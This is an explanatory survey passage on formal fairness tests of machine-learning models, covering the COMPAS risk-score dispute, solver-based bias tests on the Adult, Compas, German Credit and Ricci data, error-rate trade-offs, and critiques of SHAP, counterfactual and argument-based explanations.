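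## What have tests on criminal-risk, credit and promotion data found?

Experiments on formal fairness tests often reuse the same few public data sets, so any flaw in those data affects many studies. The best-known set describes defendants in Florida and became public through a dispute over a commercial risk score called COMPAS.

### COMPAS and the ProPublica dispute

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its vendor, Northpointe, calculated a defendant's scores from 137 questions, answered by the defendant or from criminal records. The score for the risk of reoffending runs from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is "low", 5 to 7 is "medium" and 8 to 10 is "high". Broward County, Florida, used the score mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial.

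In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of the tool and explained its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 it had assessed before trial. They matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a person as reoffending if a new offence led to an arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing.

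ProPublica had enough information to compare ratings with outcomes for 7,214 defendants. It treated medium and high scores together as a "higher" rating.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rating among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Low rating among those who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended among those with a higher rating | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher rating. Of all the people with a higher rating, 61 per cent went on to reoffend. ProPublica described this figure as how often the score was correct, but its data give an accuracy of 65 per cent when correct low ratings are also counted.

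Northpointe told ProPublica that it did not accept that the analysis accurately described the model's results. The company's researchers later defended the tool by arguing that people with the same rating reoffend at similar rates regardless of race. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025) call this property predictive parity in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*. In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) attribute part of the dispute to confusion over which meaning of fairness each side was using.

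Neither side's figures show whether COMPAS uses race. After adjusting for age, sex, prior offences, the charge and later reoffending, ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher rating. But Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula also includes education and employment, which could account for some or all of the remaining difference. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) notes that critics have rejected the claim that COMPAS depends explicitly on race.

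A solver could check whether COMPAS satisfies fairness through unawareness if given the formula, but Northpointe treated the calculations as proprietary. The answer might also be less informative than it sounds, because COMPAS satisfies this criterion automatically if race is not an input, and the gaps in the table would be just as large.

### Stand-in models

Formal studies of "Compas" explain models that researchers trained on the records ProPublica published, rather than COMPAS itself. Some of these models predict reoffending, while others imitate COMPAS's scores. For example, the boosted-tree model in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) predicts whether a defendant has a low score.

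A proof about a model that stands in for COMPAS doesn't establish the same result for COMPAS itself, even if the model predicts COMPAS scores well. *Partial Order in Chaos* examines the Rashomon set, which is all the models of a given kind that fit the data about equally well. Some of these models may rely on race while others get similar results from age and prior offences. A solver can prove that one model depends on race, but this doesn't show which of the models COMPAS resembles.

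### The 2020 experiments

In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues tried their tests for models and data sets on four collections of records. Besides Compas, they used the Adult data from the US Census Bureau, which record whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the German Credit data. The fourth collection, the Ricci data, comes from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case about an exam that decided which firefighters could be promoted.

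The researchers turned every feature into yes-or-no columns. They then checked each data set for two people with the same unprotected features but different protected features and outcomes.

| | Adult | Compas | German | Ricci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14,113 | 6,172 | 1,000 | 118 |
| Original features | 12 | 11 | 21 | 5 |
| Yes-or-no columns | 65 | 46 | 1,073 | 235 |
| Protected features | race, sex | five racial categories, sex | sex, age | race |
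| Verdict on the data | biased | biased | not biased | not biased |

The model tests used ten boosted-tree models per data set, each trained with a different one of ten parts of the data left out. Each model had 50 trees per class, with a depth of three. A solver then searched for two instances that differed in one protected feature and got different decisions.

| | Adult | Compas | German | Ricci |
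|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 20 | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| Tests passed | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest time (seconds) | 0.31 | 0.24 | 2.50 | 0.33 |
| Average time (seconds) | 12.22 | 0.56 | 87.08 | 0.36 |
| Longest time (seconds) | 63.77 | 3.37 | 1,062.32 | 0.43 |

Of the 110 tests, 108 found a violation. The two passes came from Compas models that did not depend on the racial category "Other". Based on the average times, all 110 tests took about 34 minutes in total on a laptop, so checking models of this size is practical.

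The number of failures overstates the independent evidence. The ten models for each data set were probably much alike, because any two of them shared eight-ninths of their training records. A model also fails if it has a single violation, even one that affects no real applicant.

The learning program had no information that race and sex were protected, so it treated them like any other feature. As a result, all ten Ricci models failed the test for race, even though there is a rule that ignores race and fits the Ricci data perfectly.

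### Why the German and Ricci data passed

The data-set test can find bias only if at least two people have the same unprotected features. The German data have 1,073 columns for 1,000 people, which suggests that numerical features such as the amount borrowed got a separate column for every value. Two borrowers would then match only if they had borrowed exactly the same amount and shared every other unprotected feature.

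A related experiment in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) supports this reading. Its Compas data contained 778 distinct cases and its German data 1,000. Each distinct Compas case therefore represents about eight of the 6,172 defendants on average, while every German borrower appears to be unique. A few borrowers may still match in the version used for the fairness tests, because the 2020 paper describes those data as inconsistent, meaning that two people with identical features have different outcomes.

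The German verdict is therefore weak evidence of fairness. The data would probably have passed even if the lender had treated women worse.

A coarser coding of the data could reverse this finding. Sonna and Grastien's version of the German data has only nine yes-or-no features besides gender. These allow 512 combinations, so among 1,000 borrowers, hundreds must match someone else on all nine. If any two matching borrowers differed in both gender and credit rating, the data set would be biased.

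The Ricci data have a similar weakness, with 235 columns for 118 firefighters. Most of those columns must represent exam marks, and few candidates are likely to have identical marks. But the short rule set that Ignatiev and colleagues learned is better evidence for this verdict. It classifies 97.5 per cent of the firefighters correctly from their position, oral mark and whether their combined mark exceeds 69.372. The marks therefore seem to explain the outcome without race.

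This result doesn't show whether the exam was fair. The test treats exam marks as unprotected, so it would give the same result even if the exam had put candidates of one race at a disadvantage.

### What the Compas and Adult verdicts show

The outcome in the Compas data that Ignatiev and colleagues used is whether a person reoffended, not how the COMPAS algorithm rated them. Their verdict on the data therefore doesn't confirm the known problems with the algorithm, although they wrote that it "confirms" them.

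The COMPAS rating is one of the inputs. The 11 features match the variables in ProPublica's statistical analysis, and the only variable there not otherwise accounted for is the COMPAS rating (low or higher), so this is evidently the "score factor" in the rules that Ignatiev and colleagues learned. They do not treat it as a protected feature. A Black and a white defendant with the same COMPAS rating, age group, charge and number of prior offences might therefore prove the data biased if only one of them reoffended, even though COMPAS treated them alike.

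Such pairs were almost certain to turn up. Ten of the 11 features are yes-or-no, so the other 36 of the 46 columns record the number of prior offences. With two ratings, two levels of charge and three age groups, there are at most 36 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 432 combinations of unprotected features, so the 6,172 defendants average at least 14 per combination. Since chance alone makes some people reoffend and others not, the data would almost certainly have failed the test even if race had no influence.

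The Adult verdict is also hard to interpret as discrimination, because nobody decided which of the 14,113 people would earn more than $50,000. The verdict shows that some people earned more than that while others with the same recorded features but a different race or sex did not. Unequal pay could cause this, and so could differences in their work that the 12 features don't record.

### Were the people in the model tests possible?

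In the Compas tests, the solver could pair up people who could not exist, because of how Ignatiev and colleagues handled race. They ran 60 tests on ten models, with six tests per model, one for sex and one for each of the five race columns (African American, Asian, Hispanic, Native American and Other).

White defendants have no column of their own, so they have "no" in all five race columns. Changing one "no" to "yes" gives a possible person, such as a Black defendant with the same record. But the solver could also start with a Black defendant and change "Asian" to "yes". No defendant in the data has both, because the sheriff's records give each person a single category. Ignatiev and colleagues don't mention a constraint against such combinations.

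The two passes still hold, because a model that treats all instances alike also treats all possible people alike. Some of the 108 violations may involve only impossible people, like the false alarms that Cooper and Bousdira describe. Many would probably remain if impossible people were excluded, since one realistic defendant close to the borderline between the two predictions is enough for a model that uses race to fail.

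The analyst can repair this for Compas simply by adding the condition that at most one of the five race columns is "yes". Testing one column at a time still covers every change of race, because any change can pass through the white category. For example, an Asian defendant becomes white in one step and Hispanic in the next, and all three profiles meet the condition.

The Adult data need a different remedy because they record family relationships. A search that changes only a person's sex can produce a woman recorded as a husband. Akash and colleagues change "husband" to "wife" at the same time, so that both people in the comparison are possible. In the Ricci data, a candidate's combined exam mark presumably depends on the separate marks, so a solver that isn't given the formula could produce a candidate whose marks contradict each other.

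### How accurate can a fair model be?

Because the Compas data are biased in the logical sense, a fair model, one that ignores the protected features, has to misclassify some defendants. Ignatiev and colleagues report that such a model can classify at most 4,304 of the 6,172 defendants correctly (69.73 per cent).

Of these defendants, 2,809 reoffended and 3,363 did not, so a model that always predicts "will not reoffend" is right 54.5 per cent of the time. COMPAS's accuracy of 65 per cent, measured on ProPublica's slightly larger sample, is already close to the highest achievable.

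The accuracy lost to fairness would be the difference between the ceilings with and without the protected features, but Ignatiev and colleagues give only the ceiling without them. That ceiling alone doesn't show the loss, because even a model that uses every feature makes mistakes when defendants with the same features, including race and sex, had different outcomes. Both ceilings would also be optimistic for new defendants, because each would be measured on the same records used to fit the model.

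Models that reach 69.73 per cent need at least a few hundred conditions. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore print a shorter set of five rules, with a stated accuracy of 66.32 per cent. It predicts that a person will reoffend if they have more than 17.5 prior offences and also meet at least one of these conditions:

- "score factor" is false
- they are over 45 and their charge is a misdemeanour.

The rules predict that everyone else will not reoffend.

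The stated accuracy is hard to reconcile with these rules. It requires about 4,093 correct predictions, 730 more than a model that always predicts "will not reoffend". The rules can do better than that model only by correctly predicting that someone will reoffend, and they predict this only for people with at least 18 prior offences. The stated accuracy would therefore require at least 730 such people to have reoffended, which is 12 per cent of all the defendants and more than a quarter of those who reoffended.

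The extra conditions make this even less plausible. If "score factor" is true when someone has a higher COMPAS rating, most of these 730 people would have to either have a low rating or be both over 45 and facing a misdemeanour charge. But low ratings are rare among people with so many prior offences. ProPublica's statistical model implies that a white man aged 25 to 45 with 18 prior offences and a felony charge has about a 96 per cent chance of a higher rating, even if he doesn't later reoffend.

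If "score factor" were read the other way round, the accuracy would still require 730 people with at least 18 prior offences. Swapping the two predictions would require even more. The printed threshold of 17.5 is probably a mistake, or the accuracy belongs to a different set of rules.

The rules still satisfy fairness through unawareness, since they don't use race or sex, but they do use age. Two people with 20 prior offences, a misdemeanour charge and a true "score factor" get different predictions if one is 44 and the other 50. Ignatiev and colleagues treated age as a protected feature in the German data but not in Compas, where doing so would have made this rule set fail their test.

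Race can also affect a model's decisions through the COMPAS rating. In ProPublica's figures, 59 per cent of Black defendants and 35 per cent of white defendants were rated higher risk. A model that relies on the rating can therefore treat the two groups very differently and still pass the fairness test.

### Other studies of credit, crime and work

In the experiment that counted distinct cases, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues also computed every explanation for each case. They again trained boosted trees of the same size. The Lending data cover loans from the Lending Club website, and the Recidivism data cover people released from North Carolina prisons in 1978 and 1980.

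| Data | Cases | Sufficient reasons per case | Average size of a reason | Average time per case (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5,579 | 9.4 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Lending | 4,414 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 16.4 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| Compas | 778 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| German | 1,000 | 59.2 | 7.5 | 16.9 |

A complete list of the reasons for a decision shows whether the decision is existentially fair and whether it is universally fair. The running times suggest that an auditor could get such a list for almost any decision by a model of the size tested. The slowest German case took 193 seconds and 7,829 solver calls.

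A typical Compas decision has only two or three reasons, few enough for a person to read. Decisions on the German credit data have 59 on average, so a borrower learns little from seeing just one. With so many reasons of seven or eight features each, at least one probably includes sex or age, so universal fairness is likely to fail for many borrowers. But the study was about speed, and it didn't report how many reasons contained protected features.

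In their proof of concept on German credit, Sonna and Grastien explain only Hawa's and Yahya's ratings. Two examples can't show how common proxy discrimination is among borrowers, and Sonna and Grastien leave tests on larger data sets to future work. Sonna, Momo and Grastien (2026) have since applied formal explanations to models that predict whether people in technology workplaces will seek help for their mental health. They use the explanations to choose between models and to examine whether gender influences the predictions.

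Formal explanations may be especially useful when someone has designed a model to hide its bias. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) includes tests on Compas models built to deceive LIME and SHAP. Such a model contains a detector for the artificial cases that these tools feed it, so it can use race to decide about real defendants and switch to an irrelevant feature when it detects a test. This trick fails if the solver's description of the model includes the detector, because the solver can search directly for two realistic defendants who differ only in race and get different decisions.

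Other researchers look for the reasons behind a decision without a logical description of the model. The method in *Identifying Reasons for Bias* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) compares a person with the most similar people in the data. It treats the differences between them as arguments about why the person got a worse result, then weighs these arguments to find the features that contributed most.

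In one example from the Adult data, a model predicts that a Black local-government employee with a bachelor's degree earns no more than $50,000. It predicts a higher income for five similar people, all white, and the explanation method identifies race as the main reason. One of the five is also a local-government employee with a bachelor's degree. If the model used only race, type of employer and education, comparing these two people would be enough to prove that the decision was biased. But the full data have more features, and the two people may differ in some of them. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it examines only people in the data, so it can't guarantee that a decision is free of bias.

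### Problems with the Compas records

ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases in the Compas data and found that 3.75 per cent had been matched to the wrong criminal record because of mistakes in names or dates of birth. At that rate, about 230 of the 6,172 defendants have somebody else's record. These errors may have little effect on an average over thousands of people, but they matter more for a logical test, because a single wrong outcome can be enough to make a data set "biased".

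*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) explains that ProPublica also made a sampling mistake. When ProPublica had less than two years of information about someone after their COMPAS assessment, it excluded them if they had not reoffended but kept them if they had. This raised the reoffending rate in its data from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake had little effect on the error rates that ProPublica reported for people who did and did not reoffend.

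The mistake affects accuracy figures more. After the correction, a model that always predicts "will not reoffend" would be right 63.8 per cent of the time instead of 54.9 per cent. An accuracy of 66.32 per cent looks clearly better than 54.9 per cent, but not clearly better than 63.8 per cent. The ceiling of 69.73 per cent would change too, because the extra reoffenders can alter which outcome is more common among people with the same unprotected features.

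Even perfectly accurate records would describe arrests rather than crimes. According to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), the outcome to be predicted is whether police arrest the person again within two years. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the data will record more reoffending among them. The number of prior offences has the same weakness, and the rules that Ignatiev and colleagues call fair depend heavily on that number.

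Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that biased arrest records undermine the usual claim that fairness reduces accuracy. A fair model can match such records less closely and still predict crime just as well. Using causal methods, they find racial bias in the Compas data and more of it in the predictions of models trained on them. They also report that fairness requirements can improve the prediction of violent crime.

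Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's evidence about COMPAS is less direct. They describe ProPublica's records as the tool's training data, but the records cover people whom COMPAS had already scored. Their opponents argue that Black defendants have higher scores partly because they have more prior arrests, which help predict reoffending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. That makes it hard for either side to prove its case from these records.

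A yes-or-no outcome also doesn't record when people reoffend. Han and colleagues compared how soon Black and white defendants with the same COMPAS rating were arrested again. They found no significant difference over short periods, but after about nine months a difference appeared among people with a low rating. It remained when the researchers compared people with the same score on the 1-to-10 scale. ProPublica's figures show a difference in the same direction, with 35 per cent of Black defendants with a low rating reoffending within two years, compared with 29 per cent of white defendants.

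Han and colleagues suggest that unequal access to housing, work and social support may explain the gap, though their test can't identify the cause. The result means choosing a two-year limit can affect what a study finds.

Some outcomes are also unknown. If a defendant returns to custody for breaking the terms of probation, nobody knows whether they would otherwise have reoffended. Han and colleagues use statistical methods that allow for this, but a data-set test needs a definite label for everyone. If the test counts this person as "did not reoffend", and someone of another race with the same record stayed free and was arrested, it will report the pair as proof of bias.

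## How do the results compare with error-rate audits and other kinds of explanation?

ProPublica compared COMPAS ratings with what defendants went on to do. The solver tests compare a model's decisions with one another and don't use outcomes, so a model can pass one kind of audit and fail the other.

### Passing one audit and failing the other

Suppose a model with no access to race flags every defendant with several prior arrests as likely to reoffend, and nobody else. Of the people with several prior arrests, 60 per cent reoffend, whatever their race, and 30 per cent of the rest do. But half of the Black defendants have several prior arrests, compared with a fifth of the white defendants.

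| Per 1,000 defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 150 | 240 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 350 | 560 |

The *false positive rate*, the share of non-reoffenders whom the model flagged, is 200/550, or 36 per cent, for Black defendants and 80/640, or 12.5 per cent, for white defendants. The *false negative rate*, the share of reoffenders whom the model did not flag, is 33 per cent for Black defendants and 67 per cent for white defendants. An error-rate audit would show a large racial gap, even though the model satisfies fairness through unawareness and the only sufficient reason for any flag is {several prior arrests}.

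Suppose a different model flags Black defendants with several prior arrests and white defendants under 25. Among 1,000 defendants of each race, it flags 400, of whom 240 reoffend, and misses another 180 who reoffend. The false positive rate is 28 per cent and the false negative rate 43 per cent for both races, so an error-rate audit would show no disparity. But the model flags a white 22-year-old with no prior arrests and not a Black 22-year-old with the same record. The only sufficient reason for that flag is {white, under 25}.

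### Why error rates and predictive value conflict

Error-rate audits also conflict with one another. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, compares three standards for a risk score:

- *Calibration*: people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend, whatever their group.
- *Predictive parity*: people flagged as high risk are equally likely to reoffend, whatever their group.
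- *Error rate balance*: the groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

Let p be the share of a group that reoffends (its base rate), PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR the two error rates. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If p is the share of a group who reoffend, the model correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying these two quantities gives the share of the group flagged wrongly, and dividing that by 1 − p, the share who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

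If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. In Chouldechova's version of the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If both groups had a PPV of 60 per cent and an FNR of 40 per cent, their false positive rates would be 42 and 26 per cent. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated and had predictive parity when "high risk" meant a score above 4 or above any higher cut-off, but that its error rates were unbalanced at every cut-off.

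The imbalance matters when a flag brings a harsher penalty. Chouldechova shows that, among people who would not reoffend, the gap between groups in average penalty equals the gap in false positive rates times the extra penalty. If a flag meant 30 more days in custody, then at the rates ProPublica reported, Black defendants who did not reoffend would spend about six more days in custody, on average, than white defendants who did not reoffend.

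Explanations of single decisions cannot settle this conflict, because an explanation depends only on the model and one person's features, while error rates also depend on how common each combination of features is and on who reoffends. If the model that counts arrests were used in a county where both races had the same arrest records and reoffending rates, its error rates would be equal for both races, but every explanation would stay the same. To choose between predictive parity and balanced errors, a court must decide who should bear the harm from mistakes. Using a different cut-off for each race can bring error rates closer together, but the decision on anyone whose score falls between the two cut-offs would then depend on race.

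### The dispute over unawareness

Ignatiev and colleagues, who derived their test from axioms, defend fairness through unawareness as a purely logical standard that doesn't depend on a representative sample. The standard also gives each person a claim of their own. Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023), in *PreCoF*, reject unawareness as a remedy but describe a weakness of group measures that helps defenders of unawareness. A college could admit equal shares of two groups by screening the majority carefully and picking minority applicants at random, which would be unfair to hard-working minority applicants. Goethals and colleagues also cite Wachter's argument that decisions based on characteristics people can't change are likely to rest on stereotypes.

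They argue against unawareness, the practice of leaving out the protected feature, on the grounds that other features can stand in for it and that removing every correlated feature may leave nothing useful. They trained random forests on five data sets, with and without the protected feature, and measured the gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions.

| Data | Protected feature | Gap with it (percentage points) | Gap without it |
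|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | sex | 17.0 | 17.1 |
| Catalonia juvenile offenders | foreign origin | 17.5 | 11.9 |
| Communities and Crime | race | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Student performance | sex | 4.3 | 11.5 |
| Law school | race | 15.9 | 14.3 |

The student data are the strongest example of removing a protected feature and widening the gap between groups. Girls had higher marks on average than boys, but more of them went to the school with the lower average. When sex was removed, the forest relied on the school and predicted success for even fewer girls. In three of the five data sets, however, removing the protected feature narrowed the gap. The results therefore show that unawareness is an unreliable way to reduce group differences, though it does not usually make them worse.

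Another objection is that a model may need a protected feature to reveal a disadvantage. *From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025) discusses an algorithm designed for Austria's employment service. The algorithm lowered a jobseeker's predicted chances of finding work for being female, having care responsibilities or lacking European citizenship. People with predicted chances below 25 per cent did not get the service's support. The mathematician Paola Lopez argues that such a model can reinforce inequality when it is used to withhold help, but that the same predictions could expose the inequality so that it can be addressed politically. A model that ignored sex would be less useful for that purpose.

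Drawing on Lopez's work, Fahimi and colleagues distinguish bias that arises when data misrepresent people from bias that arises when data accurately reflect an unequal society. Developers can fix the first kind within the system, but the second calls for political remedies. A sufficient reason containing "female" does not distinguish between the two kinds.

### Feature scores

Many auditors use SHAP, which is based on Shapley values from game theory, to check whether a model uses a protected feature. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, show that even exact Shapley values can mislead. In their example, a model with four yes-or-no features outputs 1 if feature 1 is absent and exactly one of the other three is present, and 0 otherwise.

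For an instance with none of the four features, the output is 0 and the only sufficient reason is {2, 3, 4}. Feature 1 appears in no sufficient reason, so it is *irrelevant* to this decision. Yet its Shapley value is 0.17, which is larger in absolute value than the −0.12 that each of the other three features receives.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked every non-constant yes-or-no function of four such features, 65,534 in all, at each of its 16 instances.

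| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Share of all instances |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The most serious errors are much rarer when counted by instance instead of by function. The functions are also tiny, and most look nothing like a trained model, so the percentages may not carry over to real audits.

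The effect of such an error on an audit depends on whether the auditor is investigating one decision or the whole model. If feature 1 were sex, its score would wrongly suggest that sex mattered to this decision, but would correctly indicate that the model uses sex elsewhere. When features are independent and the calculation is exact, a feature that the model never uses always scores zero, so a nonzero score for a protected feature proves that the classifier is biased. A score of zero doesn't prove that the classifier is unbiased, because a relevant feature can also score zero.

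Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the scores were never meant to measure whether a feature belongs to a sufficient reason. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that earlier advocates had promised more, including that the scores would reflect "any effect the features might have" on the output. It adds that the features with misleadingly high scores are also useless for changing the decision. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) notes that what these values mean as measures of importance remains ambiguous, despite the axioms used to justify them.

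A more constructive reply keeps Shapley values but changes the *characteristic function*, the rule that gives each set of features a value. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the errors to the function SHAP uses, which is the model's average output when the features in the set are fixed. Létoffé and colleagues instead base the function on the logical definition of an explanation, so that a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

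The simplest such rule gives a set the value 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 if it doesn't. For Bob, whose sufficient reasons are {G, M} and {G, R}, good grades score 2/3, being male and coming from a rich town score 1/6 each, and the failed exam scores zero. A positive score for a protected feature proves that the decision is not universally fair, but it doesn't show whether the decision is biased. Lisa's sufficient reasons are {G, E} and {G, R}, so her home town scores 1/6, the same as Bob's, although her admission is unbiased and his is biased.

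### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations are better for detecting biased decisions because they show what would change a decision. Goethals and colleagues call a refusal *explicitly biased* if changing only the protected feature would reverse it, which is the definition of a biased decision applied to refusals. They extend this to combinations of protected features, such as race and sex together. On the Adult data, the model would have predicted a high income for 13 women if they had been men, and for one man if he had been a woman.

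Their method, PreCoF, also looks for *implicit bias* in models trained without the protected feature. For each remaining feature, it measures how often changing that feature alone would reverse a refusal in each group, then subtracts the unprotected group's rate from the protected group's. The features with the largest differences are candidates for closer examination.

In their small example, a model predicts that a student will fail if they attend School 2 or have a low IQ. It predicts failure for four girls, all with high IQs at School 2, and for three boys. Changing the school would reverse the prediction for all four girls but only one of the boys, so the score for school is the difference between those proportions, 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Hobbies are more closely correlated with sex in these data, but they score zero because the model doesn't use them. A method that looks only for features that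 statistically explain the gap between girls and boys could have attributed all of it to hobbies.

One of the boys attends School 2 and has a low IQ, so he would have to change both to pass. PreCoF doesn't count him for either feature because it changes one feature at a time. In formal terms, it counts features necessary for a refusal and misses contrastive explanations with more than one feature. For numerical features it tries only ten values, so it can also miss a change that would work.

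On real data, PreCoF identified marital status for women in the Adult data, school for girls in the student data and national group for foreigners in the Catalan data. National group was an obvious proxy for foreign origin, and removing it as well reduced the gap from 11.9 points to 1.0, while accuracy fell from 72.4 to 70.8 per cent. On Compas, every feature appeared more often in the explanations of defendants who were not African American. These defendants were closer to the model's cut-off, so a single change was more often enough to alter the decision. The Compas scores therefore partly reflect each group's distance from the cut-off.

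Another weakness of ordinary counterfactual tools in an audit is that a person may have many counterfactual explanations, and whoever runs the tool can influence which one it returns. Goethals and colleagues therefore check every feature. When they used an existing tool called NICE instead, it found similar patterns but missed some cases of explicit bias.

### Arguments among similar people

Waller and colleagues treat the differences between a person and similar people as arguments. Each of the person's feature values starts with a weight of 1. Similar people with the better outcome "attack" every value on which they differ from the person, and an attack is stronger when more of them share the attacking value. The final weight of a value a is

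s(a) = 1 / (1 + Σ π(b, a) × s(b))

where the sum covers the values b that attack a, and π(b, a) is the strength of each attack. For the Black local-government employee in the Adult data, this formula gives about 0.48 for type of employer, 0.39 for education and 0.29 for race. The lowest weight marks the main reason.

Nobody has to list the protected features beforehand, so the method could reveal an unexpected one. But the weights measure how the person differs from better-treated neighbours, not what the model uses. If all five neighbours differed from the person in race and also worked longer hours, race would receive as many attacks as hours, even if the model used only hours.

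### Hiding bias from an explanation

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, tested whether a company could hide a model's bias from both tools. They started with models that used only race (on the Compas data and on data about crime in US communities) or only sex (on the German Credit data). They then disguised each model so that it behaved differently on the artificial cases the tools generate. The table shows how often an innocuous feature replaced the protected one at the top of the explanation.

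| Data | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Decisions kept in the version aimed at SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The versions designed to deceive LIME made the same decisions as the original biased models on every held-out case, while those designed to deceive SHAP changed up to a quarter of the decisions. SHAP was also harder to deceive when the disguise relied on two innocuous features, with success rates of 67 per cent on Compas and 71 per cent on the crime data. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the Compas experiment and found combinations of LIME and SHAP that detected the bias substantially better than either tool alone. These combinations don't guarantee detection, since a designer who knows about them could try to deceive them too.

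A formal guarantee blocks this kind of attack if the solver has the whole model, including the disguise, because the solver can then compare realistic defendants directly. Changing the recorded race of real defendants and rerunning the model would probably also expose these particular disguises, unless the designer had prepared for that test, and it doesn't require a solver.

A company could still deceive in other ways. It could give the auditor a different model from the one it uses, or replace the model after the audit. It could submit a simple, fair imitation of a biased model, and the proof would then hold only for the imitation. It could supply false constraints that exclude the people whose cases would reveal the bias. It could also show applicants only their fair reasons, or use a proxy. To guard against a substituted model, an auditor would need evidence that the system in use is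 the one the solver examined, such as a comparison of its logged decisions with the audited model's outputs.

### How explanations affect judgments of fairness

Even a correct explanation may not lead people to notice a problem. For *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) recruited 160 online workers in the United States to judge predictions of reoffending. The predictions came from a logistic regression model trained on Compas data, with race among its inputs. Half the participants saw predictions from a version trained on data the researchers had processed to reduce racial bias.

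Each participant saw one of four styles of explanation:

- *Influence*: how strongly each feature counts in the model.
- *Demographic*: what share of people in each category had the predicted outcome.
- *Sensitivity*: which single change would have reversed the prediction.
- *Case-based*: what share of identical past cases had the predicted outcome.

Each participant rated the fairness of the software's prediction in six cases, on a scale from 1 to 7. For two of the six, the researchers chose defendants whose prediction under the model trained on raw data would change if only their race were different. Only 23 of about a thousand test cases were like this, all close to the model's cut-off.

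Participants rated these race-dependent predictions as less fair and the model trained on processed data as fairer. Sensitivity and case-based explanations, which concern one person, revealed the difference between cases better than explanations of the whole model did. Case-based explanations also tended to make predictions seem less fair in general, partly because participants thought a few matching cases were not enough to justify a decision.

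For a race-dependent case, a sensitivity explanation stated that the prediction would have been different if the defendant had been of the other race. This is a contrastive explanation containing only a protected feature, and one participant called what it revealed "racial profiling". But it lowered ratings mainly among people who already thought it unfair to use race. The participants who considered using race fair or were neutral, about a third of the total, did not react the same way.

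That last finding calls for some caution. The researchers expected sensitivity explanations to be especially effective at exposing race-dependent cases from the raw data, but their initial analysis found no significant effect (p = 0.66). The effect became significant (p = 0.03) only after they accounted for participants' prior views. Each of the eight combinations of explanation style and data had only about 20 participants. The participants were also not judges, who would be the users of such a tool.

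The study didn't test sufficient reasons, so it can't show whether people would recognise bias from an explanation such as {good grades, male}. Its sensitivity explanations changed one feature at a time, so they would have missed a case like Bob's. An earlier experiment by Binns and colleagues used the same four styles with invented scenarios and found no clear overall preference. Fahimi and colleagues add that, in practice, the person must receive an explanation and have the resources to act on it.

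### Are the explanations themselves fair?

Two people can get the same decision for different reasons. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) survey more than 300 publications and argue that the fairness of explanations should be studied separately from the fairness of decisions. In their example of what they call *procedural bias*, a model approves two loan applicants who differ only in a protected feature, but it counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other.

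Their proposed standard is *conditional invariance*:

P(E(X) ∈ · | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) ∈ · | X_rel = x, A = b)

Here E(X) is the explanation, X_rel the features relevant to the task, and A the protected feature. People with the same relevant features should have the same distribution of explanations, regardless of group. From this condition and earlier metrics, Popoola and Sheppard derive five axioms: process consistency, counterfactual stability, distributional parity, actionability symmetry and epistemic accessibility. The last concerns whether all groups are equally able to understand and act on explanations, and Popoola and Sheppard report that no existing metric measures it.

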